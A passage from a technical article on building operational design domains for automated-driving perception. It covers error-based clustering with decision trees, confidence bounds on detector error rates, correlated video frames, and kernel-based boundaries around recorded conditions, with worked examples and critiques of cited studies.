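Dividing by rain gives 800 dry rows with 17.5% missed and 200 rainy rows with 30% missed:

0.8 × 0.289 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.315

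Distance lowers the index more, so the tree divides by distance first. (CART would also try many thresholds other than 15 metres.) Rain makes no difference among the near pedestrians, so the tree doesn't divide them further. Dividing the far ones by rain lowers the index from 0.455 to 0.440. The finished tree has three leaves: near, with 10% missed; far and dry, with 30%; and far in rain, with 50%.

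The tree shows that rain matters only at a distance. Experts struggle to specify such combinations in advance, but the tree could identify this one because it used the errors to form the clusters. Datacloud prototypes let a person look at a typical image, while a leaf gives exact limits, such as "beyond 15 metres and raining".

However, because CART chooses clusters by their errors on the training data, some divisions look good only by luck. The wrapper's developers therefore discard the training error rates and measure each leaf again on separate calibration data that represents the intended use. They report an upper confidence bound for each leaf instead of the raw rate.

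Each leaf also needs enough calibration samples. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) prunes its tree until every leaf has at least 200. If the calibration data in the example had the same counts as the table, the leaf for far pedestrians in rain would have only 100, so pruning would merge it with the leaf for far pedestrians in dry conditions. The vehicle would then use the combined miss rate of 35% for far pedestrians in rain, when the detector actually misses half of them. Collecting more rainy images would be better than keeping a leaf with too little data or hiding a bad condition in a larger leaf.

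The choice of columns also affects the tree's estimates. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) put wrappers around neural networks that identify types of blood cell. Adding the network's output as a column improved the estimates, because its positive and negative outputs were not equally reliable. For two of the four cell types, more elaborate columns brought no further improvement. The same approach should work for driving, where "no pedestrian detected" could be a useful column alongside rain and brightness.

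Conformal prediction also attaches a statistical guarantee to a model, by returning a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues compared it with the wrapper and found that the wrapper gave more reliable error probabilities for single outputs, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. The wrapper fits an ODD better because an ODD needs error probabilities tied to describable conditions.

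### Hard edges and attempts to soften them

In the example tree, a pedestrian in the rain has an estimated 10% chance of being missed at 14.9 metres and a 50% chance at 15.1 metres. The detector's actual chance of missing a pedestrian doesn't change that much in 20 centimetres. Gerber and colleagues, who use the same two distances as an example, point out that such jumps don't make the estimates statistically invalid. The 10% is correct as an average over the whole leaf, but it is probably too low for pedestrians at the leaf's far edge.

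Sensor noise makes the jump more serious. If the radar reads 14.9 metres when the true distance is 15.1, the vehicle uses the wrong leaf. *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots* (2023), which uses a tree to diagnose failures, notes that noise can cause wrong decisions near a boundary even where there is plenty of training data.

A fuzzy tree avoids the jump by sending each row down both branches with different weights. If the weight of the "far" branch rises steadily from 0 at 10 metres to 1 at 20 metres, the estimate in rain is 0.51 × 10% + 0.49 × 50% = 29.6% at 14.9 metres, and 30.4% at 15.1 metres. A soft tree does the same with an S-shaped curve whose steepness it learns from the data. A random forest instead averages many ordinary trees, each grown on a different random sample of the rows so their thresholds differ. A datacloud model also makes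 soft predictions, by blending the rules of all the clouds.

In 2022, Gerber and colleagues compared these variants on their simulated pedestrians. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, and always estimating the overall error rate would have scored 0.203. They also measured unreliability, how far the estimates differ from the observed error rates, and overconfidence, the part of unreliability that comes from estimates that are too low. Subtracting unreliability from the Brier score leaves what they call unspecificity, the variation in errors that the estimates don't explain.

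| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.001 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.004 | 0.134 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.00001 | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Group of soft trees | 0.163 | 0.00001 | 0.163 | 0.108 |

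The random forest had a slightly better Brier score than the plain tree, but its overconfidence was 0.059, while the plain tree's was practically zero. Gerber and colleagues conclude that softening is a trade-off. They consider the forest less attractive in many cases because of its overconfidence, which matters most when the estimates are used for safety.

The overconfidence gap may be partly an artefact of the calculation. To measure unreliability, one groups the rows that received the same estimate and compares that estimate with the group's error rate. A plain tree gives only as many different estimates as it has leaves, so each group is large. A soft tree gives almost every row its own estimate, so a group can contain a single row, and its error rate is then either 0 or 1. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of 0.3 then looks badly wrong. The usual remedy is to pool rows with similar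 estimates first, and Gerber and colleagues don't mention doing this. The soft tree's unspecificity of 0.00001 also suggests an artefact. Taken literally, it would mean that the estimates tell hits from misses almost perfectly, which is hard to believe of the method with nearly the worst score. The overall Brier scores don't depend on the grouping, so this problem doesn't affect the forest's small advantage or the soft trees' poor results.

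Even so, a good reason to prefer the plain tree for deriving an ODD is that every row falls in exactly one leaf, so engineers can count the errors in each leaf and calculate a confidence bound. A blend of several leaves has no rows of its own to count. Blends are also harder to explain. A person checking an estimate from a plain tree follows a single path, but up to 256 leaves can contribute to an estimate from a fuzzy tree with eight levels of splits.

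A more recent proposal, Smits's *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (2026), keeps the plain tree and marks doubtful cases by putting a zone around each threshold. Rows outside the zones follow one branch. A row inside a zone gets a weighted blend of both branches and is flagged as close to a boundary. Smits tested five ways of setting the zone's width on 71 general classification datasets. With the recommended one, the tree flagged 16.7% of cases and was right on 74.0% of the others, compared with 72.2% for a plain tree on all cases. Accuracy over all cases barely changed, so the benefit came from identifying the harder cases rather than classifying them better. The method failed on some datasets. On one about credit risk, it flagged 48% of cases and was right on 68.1% of the rest, below the plain tree's 71.3%.

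None of those datasets concerns perception errors, and the recommended width would probably work badly for them. It is the distance from the threshold to the nearest training row on the "wrong" side, such as a missed pedestrian among the near ones. Detectors miss some pedestrians at every distance, so with a million rows there will almost certainly be one within a few centimetres of any threshold, and the zone will shrink to almost nothing. Smits proves that the width shrinks towards zero as data accumulates. Another of the five methods looks more promising. It draws repeated random samples of the rows, finds the best threshold in each and uses the spread of those thresholds as the width. But it is slow, and Smits left it out for datasets with more than 20,000 rows.

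Engineers can get much of the benefit more simply by making the zone as wide as the sensor's known error and using the worse of the two neighbouring estimates inside it. If the radar in the example is accurate to half a metre, a pedestrian measured at 14.9 metres in the rain gets the 50% estimate. The leaves and their error counts stay the same, but the vehicle is too cautious in a narrow band on the near side of each threshold.

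## Estimating how reliable perception is in each cluster

Engineers want to know how often a detector will fail in a cluster on future drives, but they can only count how often it failed in the images they recorded. With few images, the two rates can differ a lot. In the constructed example below, engineers have independent images from four clusters and an error limit of 2%, the highest error rate at which they accept a cluster into the ODD.

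| Cluster | Errors | Images | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8 | 4,000 | 0.20% |
| Light rain | 9 | 900 | 1.00% |
| Rain at night | 0 | 120 | 0.00% |
| Fog | 2 | 40 | 5.00% |

Rain at night has the lowest observed error rate of the four clusters, and only fog's rate is above the limit. But a detector with a true error rate of 2% in rain at night would make no errors on 120 images about 9% of the time, so zero observed errors is weak evidence that the true rate is below the limit.

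### An exact upper bound

An upper confidence bound is more useful because it gives the highest true error rate that would not make the observed result very surprising. The exact version, the Clopper-Pearson bound, takes three steps to calculate.

1. Assume a true error rate *p*. If the images are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at most *k* errors is the sum of the chances of exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* errors:

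   P(at most *k* errors) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* images contain the errors.
2. Choose a tolerable risk that the bound is wrong, for example 5%.
3. Raise *p* until the chance in step 1 falls to 5%. That value of *p* is the upper bound at 95% confidence.

For rain at night, *k* is 0, so the equation is (1 − *p*)¹²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/120), or 2.47%. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives nearly the same answer, 2.5%. This shortcut works for any error-free sample of more than about 30 images. With one or more errors, the equation has no such simple solution, but statistical software can compute the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

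| Cluster | Observed error rate | Exact 95% upper bound | Below the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.20% | 0.36% | yes |
| Light rain | 1.00% | 1.74% | yes |
| Rain at night | 0.00% | 2.47% | no |
| Fog | 5.00% | 14.9% | no |

Rain at night now fails despite having no errors in 120 images, while light rain passes with nine errors in 900 because the larger sample gives a much more precise estimate of the error rate.

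A detector can fail this test in a cluster even if it performs well there. With a true error rate of 2%, it would make two or more errors in 40 foggy images about 19% of the time, so fog might be acceptable. The engineers exclude fog because they lack evidence that it is safe, and more images could confirm or reverse that decision.

The 95% means that if engineers collected new images many times and calculated a bound each time, at most 5% of the bounds would fall below the true rate. This holds only if the images are independent and have the same mix of conditions that the vehicle will meet within the cluster.

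### The normal approximation

Salvi and colleagues use a simpler calculation. They add a margin to the observed rate γ of a cluster with *n* images:

Δ = v √(γ(1 − γ) / *n*)

The formula treats the observed rate as normally distributed around the true rate, and the multiplier v sets the confidence level. Salvi and colleagues print v = (100 + q)/200 for a confidence of q percent and call it a quantile of the standard normal distribution. For q = 95 this gives 0.975, which is a probability level. The multiplier should be the normal quantile at that level, 1.96, the point below which 97.5% of the distribution lies. The mistake may well be only in the printed formula, but anyone who copies it will get margins about half as wide as intended. At the 99% level that the study appears to use for its safety evidence, the printed formula gives 0.995 instead of 2.58.

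The table applies both multipliers to the constructed example, with q = 95.

| Cluster | Rate + margin, v = 0.975 | Rate + margin, v = 1.96 | Exact 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.27% | 0.34% | 0.36% |
| Light rain | 1.32% | 1.65% | 1.74% |
| Rain at night | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.47% |
| Fog | 8.4% | 11.8% | 14.9% |

With no errors, γ is zero, so the margin is zero whichever multiplier the engineers use. The formula would therefore admit rain at night, and would have done so after a single error-free image. The corrected multiplier also gives bounds that are too low in the other three clusters. A one-sided bound with a multiplier of 1.96 nominally has 97.5% confidence, so these bounds should be higher than the exact 95% bounds, but all of them are lower.

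Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the approximation can be unreliable even with hundreds of samples. When the true error rate is 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 samples, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. With 592 samples, one observed error gives an upper limit of 0.4997%, just under the true rate. The interval is therefore too low when there is one error, which happens about 15% of the time, or none, which happens about 5% of the time. Nearly all of the misses are dangerous because they make the detector look better than it is. Brown and colleagues also find that with 45 or fewer samples, as in the fog cluster, a nominal 99% interval contains the true rate less than 99% of the time, whatever that rate is.

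They don't recommend the exact interval either, because it is usually wider than necessary and they also value short intervals. They prefer alternatives such as the Jeffreys interval, which starts from a standard prior distribution, a description of which error rates seem plausible before seeing any data. This advice is sensible for most purposes, but the one-sided 95% Jeffreys bound for rain at night is about 1.6%, which would admit the cluster. Because no errors were observed, much of the difference between the Jeffreys and exact bounds comes from the prior. A safety engineer who has no good reason to favour low error rates in advance should accept the higher exact bound.

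An assessor who has prior evidence can use it without specifying a complete prior distribution. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses a few of the assessor's specific beliefs instead. It considers all the prior distributions consistent with those beliefs and finds the lowest confidence any of them would give that the failure probability is below a given limit. The assessor doesn't have to make up details they don't know, but the result still depends on the stated beliefs being right.

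### Judging several clusters at once

Each exact bound in the example has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The ODD relies on every accepted cluster being good enough, so the risk of a mistake grows with the number of clusters tested. If the true rate in all four clusters were just above the limit, the chance of wrongly admitting at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With ten clusters, the number Salvi and colleagues found in their driving images, it would be about 40%.

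The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated risk by the number of clusters. For four clusters and a total risk of 5%, each bound may have a risk of 1.25%, so the engineers calculate each at 98.75% confidence. The bounds rise to 0.42% for clear days, 2.03% for light rain, 3.59% for rain at night and 18.8% for fog. Light rain is now just above the 2% limit, so only the clear-day cluster is accepted. The engineers could use a slightly less strict correction because the four samples are independent, but it also gives a bound of 2.03% for light rain.

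An engineer who only wants to know about light rain can reasonably use the uncorrected 1.74%. The correction is necessary when the safety argument depends on every accepted cluster being below the limit, as it does for an ODD built this way.

The engineers must correct for every cluster they considered, including the ones they rejected. Suppose they see the two errors in fog, drop fog from the list and correct for only three clusters. The bound for light rain becomes 1.97%, and light rain passes. But they would have admitted fog if its images had shown few enough errors, so fog contributed to the overall risk and the correction must include it.

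One wrong label could also reverse a result this close to the limit. With eight errors instead of nine, the bound for light rain would be 1.88% even after correcting for four clusters. The engineers should therefore look at all nine images again before relying on either decision. They should also check a sample of the images scored as correct, since looking only for errors to remove would bias the result.

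### Choosing clusters and measuring them on the same images

Correcting for four clusters is enough only if the engineers fixed the four in advance. A clustering algorithm that uses the errors may compare thousands of possible groups, and it will tend to select those that look unusually good or bad by chance.

Suppose the detector's true error rate is 3% everywhere, and an algorithm compares 100 separate groups of 150 images. Each group has about a 1% chance of containing no errors, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is error-free is 65%. If the algorithm picks an error-free group and the engineers use the same images to calculate an upper bound on the error rate, they get 1.98% and accept it. On 150 new images from the same conditions, the detector would make an average of 4.5 errors.

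Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI*, warns that uncertainty estimates based on development data can be overconfident on new data for this reason. Uncertainty wrappers avoid this by using separate calibration data. A misleading split can still make a leaf less useful, but measuring the leaf's error rate again on the calibration data corrects the estimate.

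This problem affects the datacloud method less because it groups images mainly by their conditions, but errors still determine which clouds count as reliable. Salvi and colleagues appear to calculate the clouds' error rates from the same images they used to learn the clouds and their rules. They used their validation images to test runtime monitors. Also using those images to measure error rates in the fixed clouds would have removed most of the concern but widened the bounds.

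When a condition is rare, splitting the data leaves too few images to estimate its error rate precisely. Half of 40 foggy images is 20, and even if perception makes no errors on those 20, the upper bound on its error rate is 14%. It is then better to define the fog cluster from general knowledge, without looking at the errors, and save all 40 images for measuring the error rate.

### Frames that repeat one another

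Counting nearly identical video frames as independent makes a confidence bound much too low. If the detector misses a parked van in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, so the 600 images from a minute of fog at ten frames a second provide far less information than 600 independent images would.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* shows that errors on repeated images of the same traffic sign are correlated. A vehicle approaching a sign photographs it repeatedly, and the software combines the results by majority vote. If two independent results each had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. Multiplying the uncertainties this way gave overconfident estimates at almost every level in the study, because conditions that change slowly or not at all cause the same mistake repeatedly.

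The size of the study's calibration set can mislead. The researchers made its 329,280 images by applying 28 artificial weather and lighting settings to photographs of just 392 sign approaches. They then used ten consecutive images from each version of an approach, so the minimum of 200 samples per leaf could come from as few as 20 series. For a leaf with 200 independent images and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.4% at the study's 99.9% confidence level. The bound would rise to 29% if the results within each series were always the same, because the leaf would then contain only 20 independent results. The real value is probably in between, since the sign becomes larger in the image and easier to recognise as the vehicle approaches.

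Survey statisticians handle partial repetition with an effective sample size. If the data consist of equally long sequences of *m* images, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a sequence, then

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 error-free images come from 50 drives, with 20 images per drive, treating them as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate. If images from the same drive have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is about 95 images and the bound rises to 3.1%, which is too high for a 2% limit. Engineers can't estimate the correlation from an error-free sample, so they have to estimate it from a cluster with more errors, and a cautious guess is better than assuming zero.

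The safest choice is to use one image per drive. Salvi and colleagues come close to this, because BDD100K has labels for only one frame per video, although two videos may come from the same trip. Another approach keeps all the frames but takes one result from each drive. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides a system's possible states into regions and bounds the perception error in each separately. It keeps only the largest error in a region from each recorded run, so correlation within the run no longer matters.

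For an object detector, the equivalent is to count each foggy drive as one trial, which fails if the detector makes any error. This gives a limit on the share of drives with an error, which is usually much higher than the share of images with one. Engineers therefore can't compare this limit with one meant for single images. It may still be closer to what they need, because correlated errors produce runs of consecutive misses, which are more dangerous than isolated ones.

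### Good and bad conditions in one cluster

A cluster can pass every test so far and still contain conditions in which the detector is unacceptable. Suppose the vehicle records only rain and the time of day, so lit and unlit streets fall into the same "rain at night" cluster. The detector fails in 0.5% of images from lit streets and 12% of those from unlit ones. If nine in ten images come from lit streets, the average is

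0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 12% = 1.65%

With 10,000 independent images and 165 errors, the 95% upper bound is 1.88% and the cluster passes, even though the detector fails six times as often as the limit allows on an unlit street. Collecting more images would move the bound closer to 1.65% and make the engineers more confident in an average that is wrong for both kinds of street.

Engineers can check whether a cluster's errors gather in particular drives or places. If every image in the cluster has the same chance of an error, the errors should be spread among independent drives roughly as chance would predict. If a few drives contain most of the errors, an unrecorded condition may be responsible. Repeated frames can cause the same pattern, so the engineers have to look at the images to find the cause. If street lighting explains the errors, they can record it and divide the cluster. They then need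 fresh data to estimate reliability in the new clusters, because the old errors suggested the division.

If the vehicle can't recognise an unlit street, dividing the cluster has no effect on the road. The engineers would then have to exclude rain at night altogether, or show that the detector is good enough on unlit streets alone.

Averages can also hide how serious the errors are. *When and How Severely* (2026), which tests driving models under sensor noise, notes that two disturbances can cause the same average error in the planned path while one causes mostly small deviations and the other many severe ones. It therefore gives each driving scenario two limits, one on the amount of noise and one on the rate of severe failures. It found that a single noise limit for all six scenarios was too strict for four of them. An object detector could have two similar limits, one for all misperceptions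 and one for hazardous ones.

### How many images admit a new cluster

Engineers who want to add fog to an ODD should work out in advance how much evidence they need. The smallest sample that can pass has no errors. For an error limit *L* and a tolerated risk α, it must satisfy (1 − *L*)ⁿ ≤ α, so

*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *L*)

| Error limit | 95%, one cluster | 95% overall, four clusters | 99.9%, one cluster | 99.99%, one cluster |
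|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 217 | 342 | 456 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 43,819 | 69,075 | 92,099 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2% takes 149 independent images with no errors. Lowering the limit to 0.01%, or one error in 10,000 images, takes about 30,000. Halving the limit roughly doubles the number of images needed, but raising the confidence level adds far fewer. Going from 95% to 99.99% confidence divides the tolerated risk by 500 and only triples the sample. Gerber and colleagues could use 99.99% in their pedestrian study because a simulator supplied about 400,000 calibration rows.

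These sample sizes are minimums, and a good detector will often fail a test that uses them. A detector with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of processing 149 images without an error. Larger samples allow some errors, with one permitted in 236 images and two in 313. Engineers should choose a sample size large enough that a detector with the error rate they expect will probably pass.

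Teams should also choose the sample size before they start and keep to it, because giving every failed cluster another chance lets more bad ones pass. In light rain, 9 errors in 900 images give a corrected upper bound of 2.03%, just over the 2% limit. If the team collects another 100 images and finds one more error, the bound falls to 1.96% and the cluster passes. A detector whose true error rate is exactly 2% has a 4.9% chance of passing a test that requires no errors in 149 images. If the team may continue to 236 images and allow one error, then to 313 and allow two, the chance of passing at some point rises to 9.3%. Sequential methods permit repeated checks by making each one stricter, but the team must choose the schedule beforehand.

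Establishing even the 2% limit for rare weather takes many drives because the images must be independent. If one drive in 100 meets fog and each foggy drive contributes one image, collecting 149 foggy images takes about 15,000 drives. Sending vehicles out when fog is forecast would be much faster, but the team could end up with many images from the same few foggy mornings, on the same roads.

In the driving study by Salvi and colleagues, about ten hazardous misses in roughly 2,285 validation images give a 95% upper bound of about 0.74% on the rate of hazardous misses across the whole ODD. The evidence for each of its eight clouds is weaker. If the images were divided equally, each cloud would have about 285, and a cloud with one hazardous miss would have an upper bound of about 1.7%. Many clouds would have no hazardous misses, and the normal approximation would then give them an upper bound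 of zero.

### When the evidence expires

An error count applies only to the detector, camera and mix of conditions it was measured with. If any of these changes, the bound calculated from that count no longer describes the system on the road, however many images were used.

Retraining can improve a detector on average but make it worse in a particular cluster. The general-purpose detector that Wang and colleagues tested lost almost half of its night-time score after further training on daytime images. Engineers therefore have to measure every cluster again after retraining, including those that the new data were not meant to affect. This can take little work, because the old labelled images remain valid and they only need to run the new detector on them.

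The old images are a fair test only if the developers haven't used them for training. Teams often add the images on which a detector failed to its next training set, which is a good way to improve the detector but makes those images unusable as evidence of its reliability. If a team tests many versions on the same images and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that version's low error count will be partly due to luck. The team can compare versions on one set and save another for the final choice, but it will have to replace the second set from time to time.

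A new camera requires new recordings. A different lens, exposure setting or position on the vehicle changes the pixels that the detector receives, so the detector's error rate on the old images may not apply. The brightness and contrast scores of the images will also differ, which can move the same street into a different cluster. A small test with both cameras side by side could show whether the difference matters. Without that test, the engineers should not rely on the old bounds.

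The mix of conditions inside a cluster can change without any change to the vehicle. In the example of rain at night, the average error rate was 1.65% when one image in ten came from an unlit street. If the operator adds rural routes and the share rises to three in ten, the average becomes

0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 12% = 3.95%

The cluster is now far above its limit, even though the vehicle still records "rain at night" and the detector is the same. Ordinary ODD monitoring would not detect this, because every image satisfies the written rules. Engineers can track the routes, seasons and hours of operation, and remeasure a cluster when these change.

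The world also changes in ways that weather and lighting data don't capture. For example, Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. A test set contains only past observations, so he considers this kind of drift unavoidable in the long term. A scheduled review would catch some of it, as would continuing to sample and label images from vehicles in service.

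### What incremental learning can repair

Engineers using the datacloud method of Salvi and colleagues can resume from their saved clouds after retraining the detector. The software adds clouds for unfamiliar conditions and adjusts its rules to the new detector's errors, which fixes some of the problems above.

After the detector is retrained, the engineers must reset each cluster's error count or run the new detector on all of the old images, because the old count doesn't measure the new detector's reliability. Suppose the old detector made 20 errors on a cluster's 2,000 images, and the retrained detector makes 5 errors on the next 100. If the software continues the old count, the total is 25 errors in 2,100 images. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is then 1.66%, and the cluster passes a 2% limit. Using only the new detector's results, the upper bound is 10.2%, and the cluster fails.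 The old images can still help to describe the cluster's conditions.

The learned rules can lag in the same way. They start from the old detector's errors and change only after enough new rows arrive, and a rare cloud may receive very few.

The running accuracy that the software tracks during learning doesn't measure the detector's reliability either, because a model can score highly by correctly predicting that the detector fails on most dark streets. The score also fluctuates, so a model saved when its score reaches a chosen level tends to perform slightly worse afterwards.

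Salvi and colleagues say that the operating conditions used for learning need not be independent or come from an unchanging distribution. This helps a system learn from a stream of driving data, but the confidence bounds still require independent images from the intended mix of conditions. Frames from one long drive can therefore improve the clusters while adding almost no evidence about how reliable perception is in any of them.

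A workable compromise is to update the clouds continuously during development and freeze a copy for each release. Engineers then measure how reliable the release version of the detector is in each frozen cloud, on images that were not used to build the clouds or train the detector. The vehicle keeps using that copy until the next one has passed the same evaluation. Christensen and colleagues, whose kernel method also derives an ODD from data, leave controlled and certifiable updates for future work.

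## Drawing a boundary around the recorded conditions

Each accepted cluster consists of recorded conditions, but a vehicle on the road will mostly meet conditions that nobody recorded. If the accepted images were recorded in rain at 3 mm/h and 6 mm/h, engineers still have to decide whether 4.7 mm/h belongs in the ODD. They decide by drawing a boundary around the accepted points, and boundaries of different shapes around the same points can include very different conditions.

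In the invented example sketched below, dots show ten recorded conditions that engineers have accepted. The dots cover dry weather at every visibility down to 400 metres and rain in fairly clear air, but nobody recorded rain and mist together.

| Visibility | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h | 6 mm/h | 9 mm/h | 12 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 1,600 m | ● | hull | hull | hull | ● |
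| 1,200 m | ● | hull | hull | ranges | ranges |
| 800 m | ● | hull | ranges | ranges | ranges |
| 400 m | ● | ranges | ranges | ranges | ranges |

### Ranges and hulls

The simplest boundary is a separate range for each condition, here rain from 0 to 12 mm/h and visibility from 400 to 2,000 metres. It is easy to read, but it includes all 15 empty cells. One of them combines the heaviest rain with the lowest visibility, which both appear in the records but never together.

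A convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains every dot, like a rubber band stretched around them. It excludes the nine cells marked "ranges" but still includes the six marked "hull". One of those six is rain of 6 mm/h at a visibility of 1,200 metres, two steps from the nearest dot.

A hull always fills dents and holes, which is a problem for an ODD derived from errors. A group of conditions where the detector fails can lie in the middle of groups where it works, and a hull around those groups then includes the failing one.

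### A kernel around each recorded point

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center build a region that follows the data more closely. In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, the user chose the settings that determine how far the region extends. The revised version, described here, calculates these settings from the records.

Each recorded point gets a kernel, a bell-shaped function that gives nearby conditions an affinity between 0 and 1:

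αᵢ(**x**) = exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is the distance from condition **x** to point *i*, and σᵢ is the kernel's width. (The full method allows a different width for each condition.) The affinity is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The software then combines the affinities from all the points:

α(**x**) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(**x**))

An affinity is not a probability, although this formula also gives the chance that at least one of several independent events occurs. A condition belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity reaches a chosen threshold.

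The software rescales each condition to run from −1 to 1 before measuring distances. In the sketch, a difference of 3 mm/h in rain then counts the same as a difference of 400 metres in visibility.

The widths depend on how closely the points are spaced. Leaving out a tiny lower limit that keeps the arithmetic stable, the standard settings give

σᵢ² = d̃² ln(N) exp(−dᵢ / d̃)

where N is the number of points, dᵢ is the distance from point *i* to its nearest neighbour, and d̃ is the median of those distances. In the sketch, N is 10 and every dot has a neighbour one step away, so σ² is 2.303 × 0.368, or 0.847, and the width is about 0.92 steps.

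An isolated point gets a narrower kernel because Christensen and colleagues consider it more likely to be an outlier. With the same median and number of points, a point whose nearest neighbour was three steps away would have a kernel width of only 0.34 steps. This is cautious, but a rare condition with only one or two accepted records therefore adds very little to the ODD.

The combined affinity of rain at 6 mm/h and visibility of 1,200 metres takes only a few lines to work out:

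| Distance in steps | Dots at that distance | Affinity from each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.094 |
| √5 | 5 | 0.052 |
| √8 | 3 | 0.009 |

α = 1 − 0.906² × 0.948⁵ × 0.991³ = 0.39

No single dot contributes as much as 0.1, but the ten together give 0.39. The same calculation for every cell gives:

| Visibility | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h | 6 mm/h | 9 mm/h | 12 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
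| 1,600 m | 1 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1,200 m | 1 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 800 m | 1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 400 m | 1 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the region includes seven of the 15 empty cells, one more than the hull does. Two of the seven lie outside the hull, including light rain at 400 metres. A threshold of 0.95 would exclude all 15 empty cells but keep dry weather at 1,000 metres, which is halfway between two dots and has an affinity of 0.99. The threshold therefore matters as much as the kernels.

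When kernels have fixed settings, the region they define can spread outwards as more records arrive, because small contributions add up. Christensen and colleagues tested this on a known region, a square ten units wide with one corner cut off. With fixed settings and a threshold of 0.5, the farthest point wrongly admitted was about 1.0 units outside the region at first, and 3.4 units once there were many more records. With the revised widths, this distance shrank to 0.1. They also prove that the revised region approaches the true one as records accumulate. The proof assumes that the records are spread evenly over the true region, but driving records are usually concentrated in common weather.

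Repeated records also distort the region, since each copy adds affinity and reduces the median spacing. The software keeps only one record from each group that is indistinguishable to the sensors. In a test on a ring-shaped region, duplicates reduced the intersection over union with the duplicate-free result to 0.685, and merging them raised it to 0.936. In driving data, merging would remove many of the near-identical frames from a single foggy minute.

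### Known outside points and the threshold

Engineers often also have records that they know lie outside the ODD. The software caps the affinity at those points in a loop:

1. Find the outside point with the highest affinity. If it is at or below the cap, stop.
2. Find the kernel that contributes most to that point.
3. Multiply the kernel's squared width by a fixed factor below 1, and return to step 1.

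Suppose rain of 6 mm/h at 1,600 metres is a known outside point and the cap is 0.1. Its affinity is 0.85, and the largest contribution, 0.55, comes from the dot directly above it. Halving that kernel's squared width reduces its contribution to 0.31 and the total to 0.77. This is still above the cap, so the loop continues with whichever kernel now contributes most. Christensen and colleagues prove that the loop always ends, provided no condition is on both lists.

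The cap holds only at the outside points, so the boundary may still include a dangerous condition a short distance away. A kernel also shrinks in all directions, which can exclude acceptable conditions on the side facing away from the outside point.

Engineers set the threshold using held-out records, which are inside the ODD but have no kernels of their own. They first choose how often they are willing to exclude a condition that belongs inside, for example 5% of the time. With 99 held-out records, the software then uses the fifth-lowest affinity as the threshold. By the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction, a new record of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of falling below it. A 5% limit needs at least 19 held-out records, and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

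In tests on three known regions, limits of 1%, 5% and 10% led to false exclusion rates close to those values, while the threshold excluded 93.6% to 99.8% of points outside the region. When the threshold was left at 0.5 on a region with five conditions, the kernels admitted 86% of the points outside it, because the useful thresholds were very close to 1. The driving study by Salvi and colleagues has eight conditions, so the same problem could well arise there.

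The guarantee covers only false exclusions, which reduce availability. It does not limit how often the region includes a condition that should be outside, which is the more dangerous mistake. The guarantee also requires held-out records that resemble future ones. If engineers split the frames of each drive at random, the held-out frames will be close to recorded points and have unusually high affinities. The threshold will then be too high, and the vehicle will reject too many acceptable conditions on new drives.

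### Tests against known regions

Christensen and colleagues compared kernels with a hull on artificial regions, using 1,000 recorded points and a threshold of 0.5. False acceptance is the share of points outside the true region that the method accepts.

| True region | Overlap, kernels | Overlap, hull | False acceptance, kernels | False acceptance, hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
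| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 | 0.006 | 0.037 |
| Curved band | 0.775 | 0.338 | 0.012 | 0.080 |

The hull does slightly better on the ring because the hole is only about 6% of the full disc, so filling it barely affects the score. However, these scores are based on area and don't account for danger. If the hole were the one combination of conditions in which a detector misses pedestrians, the hull would be the worse choice despite its score.

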